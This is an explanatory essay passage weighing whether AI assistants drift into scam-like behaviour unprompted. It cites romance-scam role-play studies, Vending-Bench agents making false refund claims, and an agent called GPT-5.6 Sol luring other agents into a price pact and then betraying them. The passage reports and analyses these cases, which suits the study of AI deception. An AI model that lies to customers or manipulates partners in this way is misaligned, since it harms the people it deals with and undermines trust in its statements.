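Many studies of AI and fraud tell a model to deceive. In research on romance scams, a model may play a suitor who wins a stranger's trust over many days and then makes a request. These studies are important for crime prevention, and they confirm that models have learned how scammers talk, but they don't show that an assistant would talk that way unprompted.

There is very little evidence that assistants drift into scams. No published case appears to show one following the whole sequence of a fraudulent email unprompted, from an enticing story to gentle recruitment and a request for money. Most of the Vending-Bench lies are one-off statements, such as a false claim about a refund, that a dishonest shop might also make without any build-up.

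GPT-5.6 Sol's price pact comes closest to a confidence trick. Sol promised easy profit, drew the others in and then betrayed them, in roughly the order a con artist would. That order is weak evidence of a habit learned from scam stories, since nobody can betray a partner before recruiting one, and the profit from undercutting the others explains the betrayal well enough. Sol was also competing with other AI agents in a simulation where only its own balance counted.

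Real customers would provide better evidence. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 human users, and lists scamming customers among the behaviours the company watches for. If an agent did scam a customer there, the other checks would still apply, starting with whether the agent had seen a scam in its inbox.
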